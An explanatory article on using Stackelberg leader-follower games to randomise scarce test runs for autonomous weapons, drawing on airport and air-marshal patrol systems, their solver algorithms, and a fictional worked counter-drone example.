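# Stackelberg allocation of limited test resources across scenarios for autonomous weapons

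## Why weapons tests must be rationed, and how a leader-follower game models the choice

Stackelberg allocation of test resources is a method for deciding which situations to test when a test programme can cover only a few of them. It treats the decision as a game between two players. The tester moves first by setting the probability that each situation will be tested. The other player learns these probabilities and then picks a situation, usually one that the tester is unlikely to try. The tester therefore looks for probabilities that don't leave any attractive situation too unlikely to be tested. The method is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 described a market in which one firm sets its output first and a rival observes the choice and responds. For autonomous weapons, the practical question is what a tester gains by choosing trials at random instead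 of following a fixed list.

US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) contrasts it with human-supervised weapons, whose operators can watch and halt an engagement, and with semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The definition depends much more on the operator's role than on the machine's sophistication. There is no agreed international definition, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what the term means. The US definition is also provisional. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive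 on such weapons and ordered yearly reviews after that.

Two requirements in the existing directive add to what the test budget (the runs, range days or money available) must cover. First, tests must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", as the Congressional Research Service quotes it. The tester therefore has to cover the enemy's possible responses as well as the weather. Second, the weapon must be tested again after any change to its operating state, for instance through machine learning, so an update requires money for further tests.

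### More scenarios than runs

A scenario is one set of conditions in which the weapon can be tested, such as a swarm attack under jamming. Suppose the weapon shoots down small drones and the tester cares about eight conditions:

| Condition | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Size of attack | one drone, a handful, a swarm | 3 |
| Type of drone | four common designs | 4 |
| Height of approach | low, medium, high | 3 |
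| Jamming | none, navigation, communications, both | 4 |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, dust | 4 |
| Light | day, night | 2 |
| Terrain | desert, forest, town, coast | 4 |
| Others nearby | nobody, friendly troops, civilians | 3 |

Multiplying the last column gives 13,824 scenarios. The list leaves out the crew's experience and the state of the sensors, and adding a ninth condition with three levels would bring the count to 41,472. At four runs a day, every day of the year, running each of the 13,824 scenarios once would take about nine and a half years. A programme with forty runs can test 0.3% of them.

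The tester would not learn much from one run of each scenario either. The detection probability is the chance that a test of a flawed scenario reveals the flaw. If that chance is one in ten, and runs are independent, the tester needs 22 runs of the scenario for a 90% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, because 1 − 0.9²² is about 0.90.

Testers have long had good ways to avoid running every combination. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) drew 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. The established shortcuts include sorting inputs into groups that should produce the same behaviour and testing one member of each, concentrating on the edges between groups, and choosing combinations that cover the interactions among a few conditions at a time. These shortcuts greatly reduce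 the number of runs. In the drone example, covering every pair of levels at least once takes a minimum of sixteen runs, and a real plan would not need many times more. But the shortcuts work only if a sampled case represents the cases around it.

A person who can do a task in one setting can often do it in another. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, a briefing from a US defence research centre, point out that if you have seen an adult walk on asphalt, you can be confident they will manage sand and snow, because people have a general method of walking. You can't assume this of an autonomous system. A learned target recogniser may rely on a pattern in its training images that holds in the desert but fails on the coast, and its developers may have no way to detect this by inspecting the software.

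Richard and colleagues take this point further for agentic systems, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, call on tools and keep a memory. They identify eight assumptions behind established test methods and argue that agentic properties weaken all eight. In one of their examples, a system that recommends how to allocate forces proposes two reassignments. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups cases by type files both under "unit reassignment" and samples only one. A system that carries its own inferences from one watch to the next can also change its behaviour while its software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest. Memory also undermines the independence of repeated runs, which the figure of 22 above assumes.

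How far this transfers to weapons is open to argument. Richard and colleagues studied command and control, excluded classical machine learning, and inferred most of the strain from the properties of the systems rather than from experiments. Their case does not cover a narrow image recogniser attached to a gun, though it would cover much more if the Pentagon followed CSIS and counted the software that selects targets as a weapon in its own right. Some learned systems also look manageable. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judges in *Test and Evaluation* (2024) that present test processes are generally adequate for software that recognises major combat vehicles, because the vehicles and sensors change slowly and training data exist for many environments. It also warns that a system adapting in real time, as in electronic warfare, may meet situations its formal tests did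 not cover. The less reliable the shortcuts are, the more it matters which scenarios are run, because an untested scenario may hold a flaw that no neighbouring test would have shown.

### The game and its notation

In the testing game, the tester is the leader and commits first. The follower learns the commitment and then chooses. The tester can commit to a single test plan or to a mixed strategy, which is a lottery over test plans with stated probabilities. The follower knows the probabilities but not the draw (the plan the lottery selects), and plays a best response, which is the choice that benefits it most given the leader's commitment.

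The follower needs to consider only each scenario's coverage probability, written $c_i$ for scenario $i$, which is the chance that the tester tests that scenario under the lottery. Suppose there are three scenarios, A, B and C, and a budget of two runs. The tester runs A and B with probability 0.5, A and C with probability 0.3, and B and C with probability 0.2. Coverage is then 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.5 for C, which adds up to 2, the number of runs. If any two scenarios can share a plan, the tester can also start with any coverages between 0 and 1 that add up to 2 and find a lottery that produces them. This makes larger problems easier to handle. With forty runs and 13,824 scenarios, the tester can set 13,824 coverages instead of assigning a probability to every possible set of forty scenarios, of which there are so many that the count has 118 digits.

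Each scenario has four payoffs. If the follower picks scenario $i$, the leader receives $L_i^t$ when the draw includes a test of it and $L_i^u$ when it remains untested. The follower receives $F_i^t$ or $F_i^u$ in the same two cases. At coverage $c_i$ the expected payoffs are

$$L_i(c_i) = c_i L_i^t + (1 - c_i) L_i^u$$

$$F_i(c_i) = c_i F_i^t + (1 - c_i) F_i^u$$

Normally $L_i^t$ is larger than $L_i^u$ and $F_i^t$ is smaller than $F_i^u$, so extra coverage helps the tester and deters the follower. If a test can miss a flaw, and a miss gives both players the same payoffs as no test, the tester multiplies $c_i$ by the detection probability and treats the "tested" payoffs as the payoffs when a flaw is found. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so $L_i = -F_i$ in every scenario, tested or not.

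The smallest useful case has two equally important scenarios, A and B, and one test. The tester scores 1 if the test falls on the scenario the follower picked, and 0 otherwise. If the follower knows that the tester always tests A, the follower always picks B and the tester scores 0. A tester who tosses a fair coin scores 0.5 on average, whichever scenario the follower picks. A biased coin does worse. If it selects A 70% of the time and B 30%, the follower picks B and the tester scores 0.3 on average. The tester can publish the odds of the fair coin without losing anything, as long as the result of the toss stays hidden until the follower has chosen.

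When the stakes are unequal, the tester moves coverage towards the scenario where the follower has more to gain, and usually stops when the follower is indifferent between them. The model then needs a rule for which scenario an indifferent follower chooses. Suppose the follower gains 3 from an untested A, 1 from an untested B and nothing from a tested scenario, while the tester loses 10 from a miss at A and 2 from a miss at B. With one test, covering A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25 gives the follower an expected gain of 0.75 either way. The tester's expected loss is 2.5 if the follower chooses A and 1.5 if it chooses B. Raising A's coverage to 0.76 makes B strictly better for the follower and gives the tester an expected loss of 1.52. A smaller increase brings the loss closer to 1.5 but never to exactly 1.5. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment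 when an indifferent follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, which here means coverage of 0.75 and 0.25 and a loss of 1.5. This tie-breaking rule assumes little more than that the tester can make such a small increase.

The game does not increase the number of tests. With $n$ equally important scenarios and $m$ tests, a lottery can guarantee each scenario at most an $m/n$ chance of being tested, which is 0.3% for forty tests and 13,824 scenarios. The tester has to shorten the list before the game is useful, either by grouping scenarios or by dropping those where a failure would do little harm. Grouping again assumes that one case can represent its group, and the game cannot show whether that assumption holds.

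### Enemy, insider or bad luck

A lot depends on who the follower is, and especially on when the follower acts.

The obvious candidate for the follower is an enemy who exploits an untested weakness. The Defense Science Board gives the example of systems for suppressing roadside bombs, where the adversary adapted so quickly that the time allowed for producing a new capability could shrink to days or hours. It also notes that attackers can manipulate what a weapon's sensors take in, much as camouflage does. There is little doubt that enemies respond, but they may not move in the order the game assumes. An enemy often chooses after the tests are over, and one who has obtained the test report by then knows which scenario was drawn. In the game with two scenarios, such an enemy attacks the untested one, so the lottery catches nothing, just like the fixed plan. The lottery has a one-half chance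 of catching the weakness only if the draw stays secret or the enemy has to invest in a countermeasure before the tester draws. An enemy might also ignore the test plan and probe the fielded weapon directly.

The model fits much better when the follower is someone who acts before the test. This could be a developer deciding which functions to check carefully, or a contractor tuning a weapon to the trial they expect. The draw has not happened when they act, so no leak can reveal it. The lottery can also change what this follower does. If a developer gains 1 by neglecting a scenario that goes untested but loses 3 if it is tested, neglect is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a test exceeds one quarter. A fair coin toss between two scenarios gives each a one-half chance of being tested. The tester may then find no neglected work, which would mean the lottery had succeeded.

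When failures are not strategic, the location of flaws does not depend on the tester's plan, so choosing tests by lottery has no natural advantage. If a flaw lies in scenario A with probability 0.8 and in scenario B with probability 0.2, always testing A catches it 80% of the time, while choosing between them with a fair coin catches it only 50% of the time. In general, a lottery's expected detection rate is an average over the plans in it, so at least one of those plans does at least as well when used every time.

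A careful tester might treat such a process as hostile mainly because the estimate of 0.8 may be wrong. A new weapon with learned software has little failure history, and an engineer's guess about where it will break may be badly wrong. If the true figure for A is 0.2, always testing A catches the flaw 20% of the time, while choosing by coin toss catches it half the time, whatever the true figure is. Assuming that the flaw is wherever the tester is least likely to look therefore gives a guarantee that does not depend on the guess. But if 0.8 was right, the coin toss lowers the chance of catching the flaw by 30 percentage points, so a tester with good failure data should probably rely on the data instead. The guarantee also applies only before the coin is tossed. Afterwards, the tester has examined one scenario and knows nothing new about the other, so the guarantee may be of little use to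 a commander who has to use the weapon in the untested scenario.

The methods for solving these games at realistic size come from work for airport police and air marshals. Researchers have since applied related models to software tests, examinations, hardware verification and the evaluation of AI models. US military testers instead rely on fixed designed experiments, in which they choose scenarios in advance by statistical rules. Most of the cases below are therefore not about weapons.

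## Airport police and air marshals: where the solution methods come from

Los Angeles International Airport has eight terminals and too few police to watch all of them at once. Since August 2007 its police have used ARMOR, a program that randomly chooses where to put vehicle checkpoints on the roads leading in and which terminals to patrol with bomb-sniffing dogs. *Game Theory for Security*, by Tambe, Jain and colleagues, explains that the choice has to be random because an attacker can watch the airport before striking, and that people who draw up patrol schedules by hand are poor at avoiding patterns. The police are therefore the leader and the attacker is the follower. Guarding a target, such as a terminal or a flight, corresponds to testing a scenario.

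The terminals differ in size, passenger numbers and the mix of domestic and international flights, so choosing among them with equal odds would be unpredictable but would waste dogs on terminals that matter less. ARMOR searches for the randomized assignment with the highest expected payoff for the police, given those differences. It also allows for several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and a stated probability, which makes the problem a Bayesian Stackelberg game.

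Two later systems took the same idea to air marshals and harbour patrols:

| System | User | What the lottery decides | Solver | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police, since August 2007 | road checkpoints and dog patrols | DOBSS | several types, each playing a best response |
| IRIS | US Federal Air Marshal Service, since October 2009 | which international flights carry armed marshals | ASPEN | plays a best response |
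| PROTECT | US Coast Guard, in Boston since April 2011 and later in other ports | when boats go out, which sites they visit and what they do there | methods built on quantal response | sometimes makes mistakes |

All three maximise the defender's expected payoff, so someone has to assign numerical values to the targets. Experts can do this one by one for eight terminals. IRIS covers thousands of flights, so it derives their values from attributes of each flight. Tambe and colleagues mention passenger numbers, the populations at the origin and destination, and special events among the factors that make some flights matter more than others.

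### One linear program for each reply

*Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006) sets out the general method for solving such games. The follower's choice jumps from one target to another as the leader's probabilities change, which complicates the problem. The method avoids these jumps by fixing the follower's reply in advance.

Suppose the leader wants the follower to pick target $j$. Write $x_s$ for the probability of schedule $s$, and $L(s,j)$ and $F(s,j)$ for what the two players receive when the leader draws $s$ and the follower picks $j$. The leader then solves

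$$\max_x \sum_s x_s L(s,j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s x_s F(s,j) \ge \sum_s x_s F(s,i) \ \text{ for every target } i,$$

where the probabilities are not negative and add up to 1. The constraints make $j$ a best response. Everything here is a sum of unknowns with fixed weights, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many thousands of unknowns. The leader solves one program for each target, discards any that have no solution and keeps the best of the rest.

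In the earlier example with unequal stakes, the follower gains 3 from an untested A or 1 from an untested B, and the tester loses 10 or 2. If the tester wants the follower to pick A, A's coverage can be at most 0.75, and the lowest possible loss is 2.5. If the tester wants the follower to pick B, A's coverage must be at least 0.75, and the lowest possible loss is 1.5. The tester chooses B because the loss is smaller, which gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium found before. The tie-breaking rule follows from the use of "≥" in the constraint, since the tester can then count a tie as the reply it wants.

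The number of programs grows in proportion to the number of targets. The main difficulty is the number of unknowns, because each program needs one for every possible schedule. The Los Angeles dog teams had roughly 800 possible assignments, which is manageable, but 100 targets and 10 resources give about 17 trillion.

Having several attacker types is a second reason the problem grows quickly, because the leader has to fix a reply for every type at once. Eight terminals and four types require 8⁴, or 4,096, linear programs. DOBSS, the solver in ARMOR, combines them into one mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here those unknowns are zeros and ones that record which target each type attacks. DOBSS still needs the full list of schedules.

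### Replacing schedules with coverage probabilities

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) replaced the list with a single coverage probability for each target, as the testing game does for scenarios. With $n$ targets and $m$ resources, the game has $n$ unknowns and $4n$ payoffs. Each linear program now maximises $L_j(c_j)$ subject to $F_j(c_j) \ge F_i(c_i)$ for every $i$, with coverages between 0 and 1 that add up to at most $m$.

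The tester still has to turn the coverages into a day's assignments. One easy way is to lay them end to end along a line. With two runs and the earlier coverages of 0.8 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.5 for C, A occupies the line from 0 to 0.8, B from 0.8 to 1.5 and C from 1.5 to 2. The tester picks a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and runs the scenarios in which $u$ and $u+1$ fall. If $u$ is 0.6, those are A and C. Over many draws, this reproduces the earlier lottery exactly. The two points never fall in the same scenario, because no coverage exceeds 1.

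The fastest algorithm in the 2009 paper, ORIGAMI, doesn't need linear programs at all. It requires that guarding a target always helps the defender and always hurts the attacker, which is usually reasonable. It uses the fact that coverage is wasted on a target the attacker would not choose anyway. The defender should therefore build up a set of equally attractive targets, called the attack set, and leave everything else unguarded. If the attacker's best expected payoff is $x$, each target in the set needs coverage of

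$$c_i = \frac{F_i^u - x}{F_i^u - F_i^t},$$

with $F_i^u$ now the attacker's payoff from an unguarded target and $F_i^t$ the payoff from a guarded one.

Suppose one dog team has four terminals to protect. An attack on an unguarded terminal is worth 10, 8, 5 or 2 to the attacker, and an attack on a guarded one is worth nothing. ORIGAMI starts with the most attractive terminal and lowers $x$ until the next one becomes just as attractive, then repeats:

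| Attack set | Attacker's expected payoff $x$ | Coverage of terminals 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 8 | 0.20, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 0.50, 0.375, 0, 0 | 0.875 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.60, 0 | 2.15 |

The last row needs more than two dog teams, so the set stops growing at three terminals. The defender spreads the remaining 0.125 over these three in the proportions that keep them equally attractive. Their coverages are then 0.529, 0.412 and 0.059, and the attacker's expected payoff is 4.71 at each. Terminal 4 gets no dogs because the attacker would get only 2 there even if it were unguarded. ORIGAMI also stops if some target reaches a coverage of 1, since the defender cannot make that target any less attractive.

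The defender's own losses matter only after this calculation, when, under the tie-breaking rule, the attacker chooses the terminal in the set where the defender loses least. So a defender using ORIGAMI mostly needs good estimates of the attacker's payoffs, which it probably knows less well than its own.

ERASER, another algorithm from the same paper, works even when extra coverage does not always help. It is a mixed-integer program. The unknown $a_i$ is 1 for the target the attacker picks and 0 for all others, $d$ is the defender's payoff, $k$ is the attacker's, and $Z$ is a very large number:

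$$\max d \quad \text{subject to} \quad d - L_i(c_i) \le (1-a_i)Z, \qquad 0 \le k - F_i(c_i) \le (1-a_i)Z.$$

For the chosen target, the right-hand sides are zero, so $d$ cannot exceed the defender's payoff there and $k$ must equal the attacker's payoff. For every other target, $Z$ makes the upper limits too loose to have any effect, so the only remaining requirement is that the attacker's payoff there is at most $k$.

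Kiekintveld and colleagues timed the programs on a computer with 2 gigabytes of memory, mostly on games with random payoffs:

| Game | DOBSS | ERASER | ORIGAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles airport: 8 terminals, 6 dog teams | 0.94 seconds | 0.23 seconds | no time given |
| 20 targets, 5 resources | 4.68 minutes | 0.002 seconds | no time given |
| 3,000 targets, 25 resources | too large | 13.3 minutes | seconds |
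| 1,000,000 targets, 10,000 resources | too large | no time given | 1.51 hours (one run) |

DOBSS's running time rose exponentially with the number of targets, $n$. ORIGAMI enlarges its set at most $n$ times and updates at most $n$ coverages each time, so its work grows no faster than $n^2$. The new methods made little difference for a problem the size of the airport's, but they matter a great deal for a list of 13,824 weapon scenarios. They make the computation the easy part of that problem if the tester can set each scenario's coverage separately.

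For a given attack set, one can even write the answer down directly. The attacker's payoff is

$$x = \frac{\sum_i \dfrac{F_i^u}{F_i^u - F_i^t} - m}{\sum_i \dfrac{1}{F_i^u - F_i^t}},$$

with both sums running over the set. For the three terminals this is (3 − 1)/0.425, or 4.71 again. Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025), in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, derive closed-form results of this kind for ground forces protecting tanks from drones. Their formulas put every tank in the attack set from the start, so they need conditions on the payoffs to keep each protection probability between 0 and 1.

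The conditions are odd. In the example with eight tanks, the attacker gains 5 from hitting any of the first seven when it is unprotected. The eighth is worth 4 unprotected and 5 protected, so protecting it makes it a better target. The conditions force this result whenever protection deters attacks on the first seven. The number of defensive resources also has no effect on the payoffs, because the protection probabilities are averages over the resources and always add up to 1. ORIGAMI looks like the better tool for ordinary payoffs, and it finds the attack set by itself.

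### When one marshal covers several flights

Everything so far assumes that the defender can set each target's coverage freely. But an air marshal who flies from Los Angeles to New York has to come back, so one assignment covers at least two flights. In a small example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, one marshal can fly either a tour covering flights 1 and 2 or a tour covering flights 2 and 3. To cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each, the marshal has to fly each tour half the time, which covers flight 2 every time.

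ERASER-C, an extension of ERASER, adds a variable for the probability that each type of resource is assigned to each tour it can fly. It solved a large hypothetical air marshal problem in 1.57 seconds, while DOBSS ran out of memory after 436 seconds. But for some sets of tours, ERASER-C can produce coverage probabilities that no random assignment of resources to tours can achieve.

ERASER-C can produce coverage probabilities that no actual assignment of marshals can achieve. Suppose there are six flights in two groups of three, and a tour can cover any two flights in the same group. With three marshals, ERASER-C can give each of the six possible tours a probability of one half. Each flight is in two tours, so its calculated probability of being covered is one. But three marshals could guard all six flights only if their tours never overlapped, and each group has room for only one tour without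 overlap, so at least one flight always goes unguarded. Kiekintveld and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that all tours have two flights and that the tours form no odd cycles, such as the triangles in this example.

ASPEN, the solver in IRIS, handles more general tours with a technique called branch and price. It keeps a short list of joint schedules, each of which assigns every marshal to a tour, and proceeds as follows:

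1. It finds the best lottery over the schedules on the list.
2. It searches for the one missing schedule that would most improve the defender's payoff. Tambe and colleagues describe this search as a minimum-cost flow problem, much like routing goods through a network as cheaply as possible.
3. It adds that schedule and returns to the first step, until no missing schedule would help.

The "branch" part searches over the targets the attacker might pick and skips those that cannot beat the best answer so far. ASPEN finds the optimal lottery without listing all of the billions of possible schedules.

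Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010), in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, show that finding the defender's best strategy is NP-hard in some security games, which means that no known method is fast on all of them. The difficulty can depend on how many flights each marshal's tour covers. If the marshals are interchangeable and each tour covers two flights, asking whether $m$ marshals can guard $2m$ given flights is a matching problem, which computers solve quickly. The same question for $3m$ flights, with three flights per tour, is a famous NP-hard problem.

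Weapons testers face the same constraint. A foggy day at a coastal range covers the foggy coastal scenarios but none of the desert ones, so a tester who books range days is choosing bundles of scenarios. ORIGAMI's speed then doesn't help much, and the tester needs either an algorithm closer to ASPEN or an approximation.

### When the attacker cannot see the lottery

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) describe most of this work as assuming that the attacker observes the defender's strategy before choosing a target. But an attacker may not have watched long enough to learn the defender's probabilities, and a contractor may never see those a tester uses to choose scenarios. If neither side sees the other's strategy, the usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If the two cases required different coverage, the defender would need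 to know whether the attacker had observed its strategy.

Often the defender doesn't need to know, because in many security games the defender's Stackelberg strategies are also Nash strategies, according to Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr in *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*. This is always true of the leader's strategies in zero-sum games, and the example with scenarios A and B shows why it can also be true in other games. The tester's best commitment leaves the follower indifferent between A and B. Suppose the follower picks A one time in six and B five times in six. Adding a little coverage to A then reduces the tester's expected loss by 10 × 1/6 per unit, and adding it to B reduces the loss by 2 × 5/6, the same amount. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the coverage in the tester's best commitment is also the tester's strategy in a Nash equilibrium.

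With the same coverage, the tester loses 1.67 on average in the Nash equilibrium but 1.5 as a leader whose strategy the follower can observe. This fits the general result in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) that a leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as its Nash payoffs. A tester therefore has some reason to publish the probabilities.

Schedules can break the match. Suppose one marshal flies either a tour covering flights 1 and 2 or flight 3 alone, with these payoffs:

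| Flight | Attacker's gain if unguarded | Attacker's gain if guarded | Defender's loss if unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The defender's best commitment is to fly the tour half the time. The attacker then expects a payoff of 2 from flight 1 or flight 2 and 1 from flight 3. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, it picks flight 2, and the defender expects to lose 0.5. This works only if the attacker sees the commitment. If it couldn't, a defender who expected an attack on flight 1 or 2 would fly the tour every time, and the attacker would switch to flight 3. In the Nash equilibrium, the marshal flies the tour 75% of the time and the defender expects to lose 5, ten times as much as with the commitment.

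If the marshal may skip flight 2, the defender can cover the three flights with probabilities 0.75, 0.625 and 0.25, which is both the best commitment and a Nash strategy. In general, the best commitment is also a Nash strategy when any part of a permitted schedule is itself permitted. Weapons tests may well meet this condition, because a test crew can usually drop a planned run. The result also assumes that the attacker hits only one target, which fits weapons tests less well because a developer can neglect several functions at once.

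The benefit of randomizing also depends on how often the defender acts. An and Tambe, in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, discuss marathons and other public events, which happen too rarely for an attacker to learn the probability distribution of patrols. They write that a single plan drawn from the best randomized strategy does not necessarily beat the best fixed plan in that setting. A weapon that gets one big operational trial is in much the same position, unless someone who stands to gain can work out the fixed plan in advance.

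### Attackers who make mistakes

ORIGAMI left terminal 4 unguarded because a perfectly rational attacker would never choose it. PROTECT drops the assumption of perfect rationality and uses quantal response, a model in which the attacker is more likely to choose better targets but doesn't always choose the best one. In its standard form, the probability of an attack on target $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda F_i(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda F_j(c_j)}}.$$

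The number $\lambda$ measures how sensitive the attacker is to differences in payoff. When $\lambda$ is zero, the attacker is equally likely to choose any target. As $\lambda$ grows, the attacker's behavior approaches a best response.

In the four-terminal example, the attacker expects 4.71 from each of the first three terminals and 2 from the fourth. With $\lambda = 1$, the fourth terminal receives about 2% of attacks, so leaving it unguarded is a small risk. With $\lambda = 0.2$, it receives 16%. If an attack there would be a disaster for the police, they should probably move some coverage there from the other three, which would never be optimal in a model with a perfect attacker.

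The defender now maximises $\sum_i q_i L_i(c_i)$, an average over all the targets rather than the payoff at a single target. The coverages appear in exponentials, so linear programs no longer solve the problem, and PROTECT needed new algorithms. It also needed a value for $\lambda$. Tambe and colleagues say researchers usually set such parameters through experiments or learning, and that data on real attackers may be very scarce. A wrong $\lambda$ could be as harmful as the assumption it replaces. Quantal response is easier to justify when the follower acts often enough for someone to measure its mistakes.

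### How well the patrols worked

It is hard to know whether any of this has prevented an attack. An and Tambe point out that attacks on infrastructure are rare and that, in the model, a single attack ends the game. If a port has no attack in the ten years before a new patrol system and none in the five years after, no one can tell from that record whether the system helped. The long use of ARMOR and IRIS shows that the agencies found them workable, but not whether they improved safety.

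Evaluations of PROTECT compared its schedules with ones made by people and had a team of mock attackers study the patrols. Both methods can reveal patterns that a real attacker might exploit, but they don't show what a real attacker would do. The comparison with hand-made schedules also doesn't show how much of any gain came from the game model rather than from randomness alone. When a simulated attacker follows the same model as the solver, the simulation checks the solver's calculations but doesn't test whether the model is accurate.

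Small crimes are easier to count. An and Tambe report a trial on the Los Angeles Metro of patrols designed to catch opportunistic thieves, such as people who snatch phones. On each of two days, two teams of two officers followed the program's schedules for two hours, with seven stations assigned to each team. The officers wrote five citations and made two arrests, and they found the schedules easy to follow. An and Tambe call these good results, but the trial had no similar patrols on ordinary schedules for comparison, and two days would have been too short to compare them anyway.

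A related program, TRUSTS, schedules ticket inspections on the same network. Fare evasion is a much better test bed because about 300,000 people ride each day and one estimate puts the loss at $5.6 million a year, so a few months of revenue could show a difference. In early trials, officers kept falling behind schedule because lost travellers stopped them or they had to make an arrest. The researchers had to build a new version that recalculates the patrol on the officer's phone after each interruption. Randomly selected test plans would have the same problem, since the weapon's actual test coverage would differ from the announced coverage whenever weather or a broken sensor cancelled a run.

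Outsiders can't easily check the deployed systems, because the values that agencies place on their targets are not public. Researchers have often tested algorithms on random payoffs instead, as Kiekintveld and colleagues did for most of their timings. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) shows that random payoffs can hide the benefit of choosing plans by lottery. Suppose a leader has $n$ possible plans and all payoffs are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The follower has a best reply to each plan, and the leader's payoff from that reply is just another random number. The leader picks the plan with the highest payoff, which averages $n/(n+1)$. With 99 plans that is 0.99 out of a possible 1, so a lottery can add almost nothing, but only because the payoffs are random.

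Similarly, in a security game with 10,000 targets whose values are random, the 100 targets most attractive to the attacker are all within about 1% of the maximum value. An attack on the least damaging of those 100 would probably cause only about 1% of the defender's worst possible loss. The defender can steer the attacker to that target by putting around 1% coverage on each of the other 99, which takes less than one guard in total. Such targets are rare in practice, because places that attract attackers usually matter to the defender as well.

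Krever and colleagues therefore built games from public data. They used GPS tracks of elephants in a Cameroonian national park to place targets for poachers, and maps and census figures to value hospitals, schools and other sites in Manhattan's Chinatown. In the Manhattan game where one patrol covers several sites, the defender's best expected payoff was −0.408. The defender did much better in three randomised versions of the game, with best expected payoffs between −0.032 and −0.013. The defender's lottery covered 14 options in the realistic game but only one or two in the randomised versions. The realistic game took 838 seconds to solve, compared with 542, 116 and 1.6 seconds for the randomised versions.

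The elephant game with patrols that cover several targets was an exception to this pattern. Two of its three randomised versions left the defender slightly worse off than the realistic one, at −0.253 and −0.270 compared with −0.207. The realistic values are also partly invented, because the user chooses how much a hospital counts relative to a power line. Still, the Manhattan result matters for anyone comparing a test lottery with a fixed plan. If the payoffs are randomly generated, the fixed plan may look nearly as good as the lottery for reasons unrelated to the weapon.

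## A constructed trial of a counter-drone weapon, worked in numbers

The weapon, scenarios and figures in this example are fictional, and the arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand. A tester has cut a long list of conditions down to six scenarios and has the resources for only two tests, each of a different scenario. A scenario's "harm" is what the tester's side loses, on an arbitrary scale, if the weapon enters service with a flaw in that scenario and an enemy exploits it.

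This example assumes that the game is zero-sum. It also assumes, for now, that every scenario contains a flaw, that a test always finds it, and that the developer always repairs it. If flaws were rarer but equally likely in every scenario, all the losses below would shrink by the same factor and the best plan would stay the same.

An enemy who picks a scenario with harm $h_i$ and coverage $c_i$ can expect to cause a harm of $h_i(1-c_i)$. The tester wants the largest of these six numbers, $V$, to be as small as possible. As in ORIGAMI, every scenario that gets any coverage should be equally attractive to the enemy:

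$$h_i(1-c_i) = V, \quad\text{or}\quad c_i = 1 - \frac{V}{h_i}.$$

The remaining question is how many scenarios to cover. If the tester covers only the four most harmful, the coverages add up to 2 when $V$ is 3.38, but the enemy would then choose the fifth scenario and cause a harm of 4. With five covered scenarios,

$$V = \frac{5-2}{\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{6}+\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{4}} = 3.56.$$

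The sixth scenario offers the enemy only 2, so it needs no coverage. The last three columns compare the harm the enemy can expect under three plans:

| Scenario | Harm | Best coverage | Always test 1 and 2 | Equal odds for all six | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Swarm under jamming | 10 | 0.644 | 0 | 6.67 | 3.56 |
| 2. Attack over a town | 8 | 0.554 | 0 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| 3. Low approach at night | 6 | 0.406 | 6 | 4.00 | 3.56 |
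| 4. Attack in fog | 5 | 0.287 | 5 | 3.33 | 3.56 |
| 5. Unfamiliar type of drone | 4 | 0.109 | 4 | 2.67 | 3.56 |
| 6. Single drone on a clear day | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

The best fixed plan tests the swarm and the town, and the enemy attacks at night, causing a harm of 6. The best lottery cuts that harm by 41%. A lottery with equal odds gives a harm of 6.67, worse than the fixed plan, because it leaves the swarm untested two times in three.

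No other plan can guarantee less than 3.56, because the enemy can pick among the first five scenarios with probabilities proportional to 1/harm, which means 12% for the swarm and 30% for the unfamiliar drone. The expected harm without any tests is then 5.94. Testing any of the five scenarios removes 1.19 of it, so two tests leave 3.56. The enemy picks the swarm least often even though it is the most harmful of the five, but it is also the scenario most likely to be tested.

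The guarantee holds whatever the enemy's goals are. An enemy who cares more about fog than about swarms still causes an expected harm of at most 3.56, because no entry in the last column is higher. But the guarantee depends heavily on the tester's harm figures. If a flaw in the clear-day scenario would really cause a harm of 6, the enemy can cause the full 6 by choosing that scenario, and the lottery is no better than the fixed pair.

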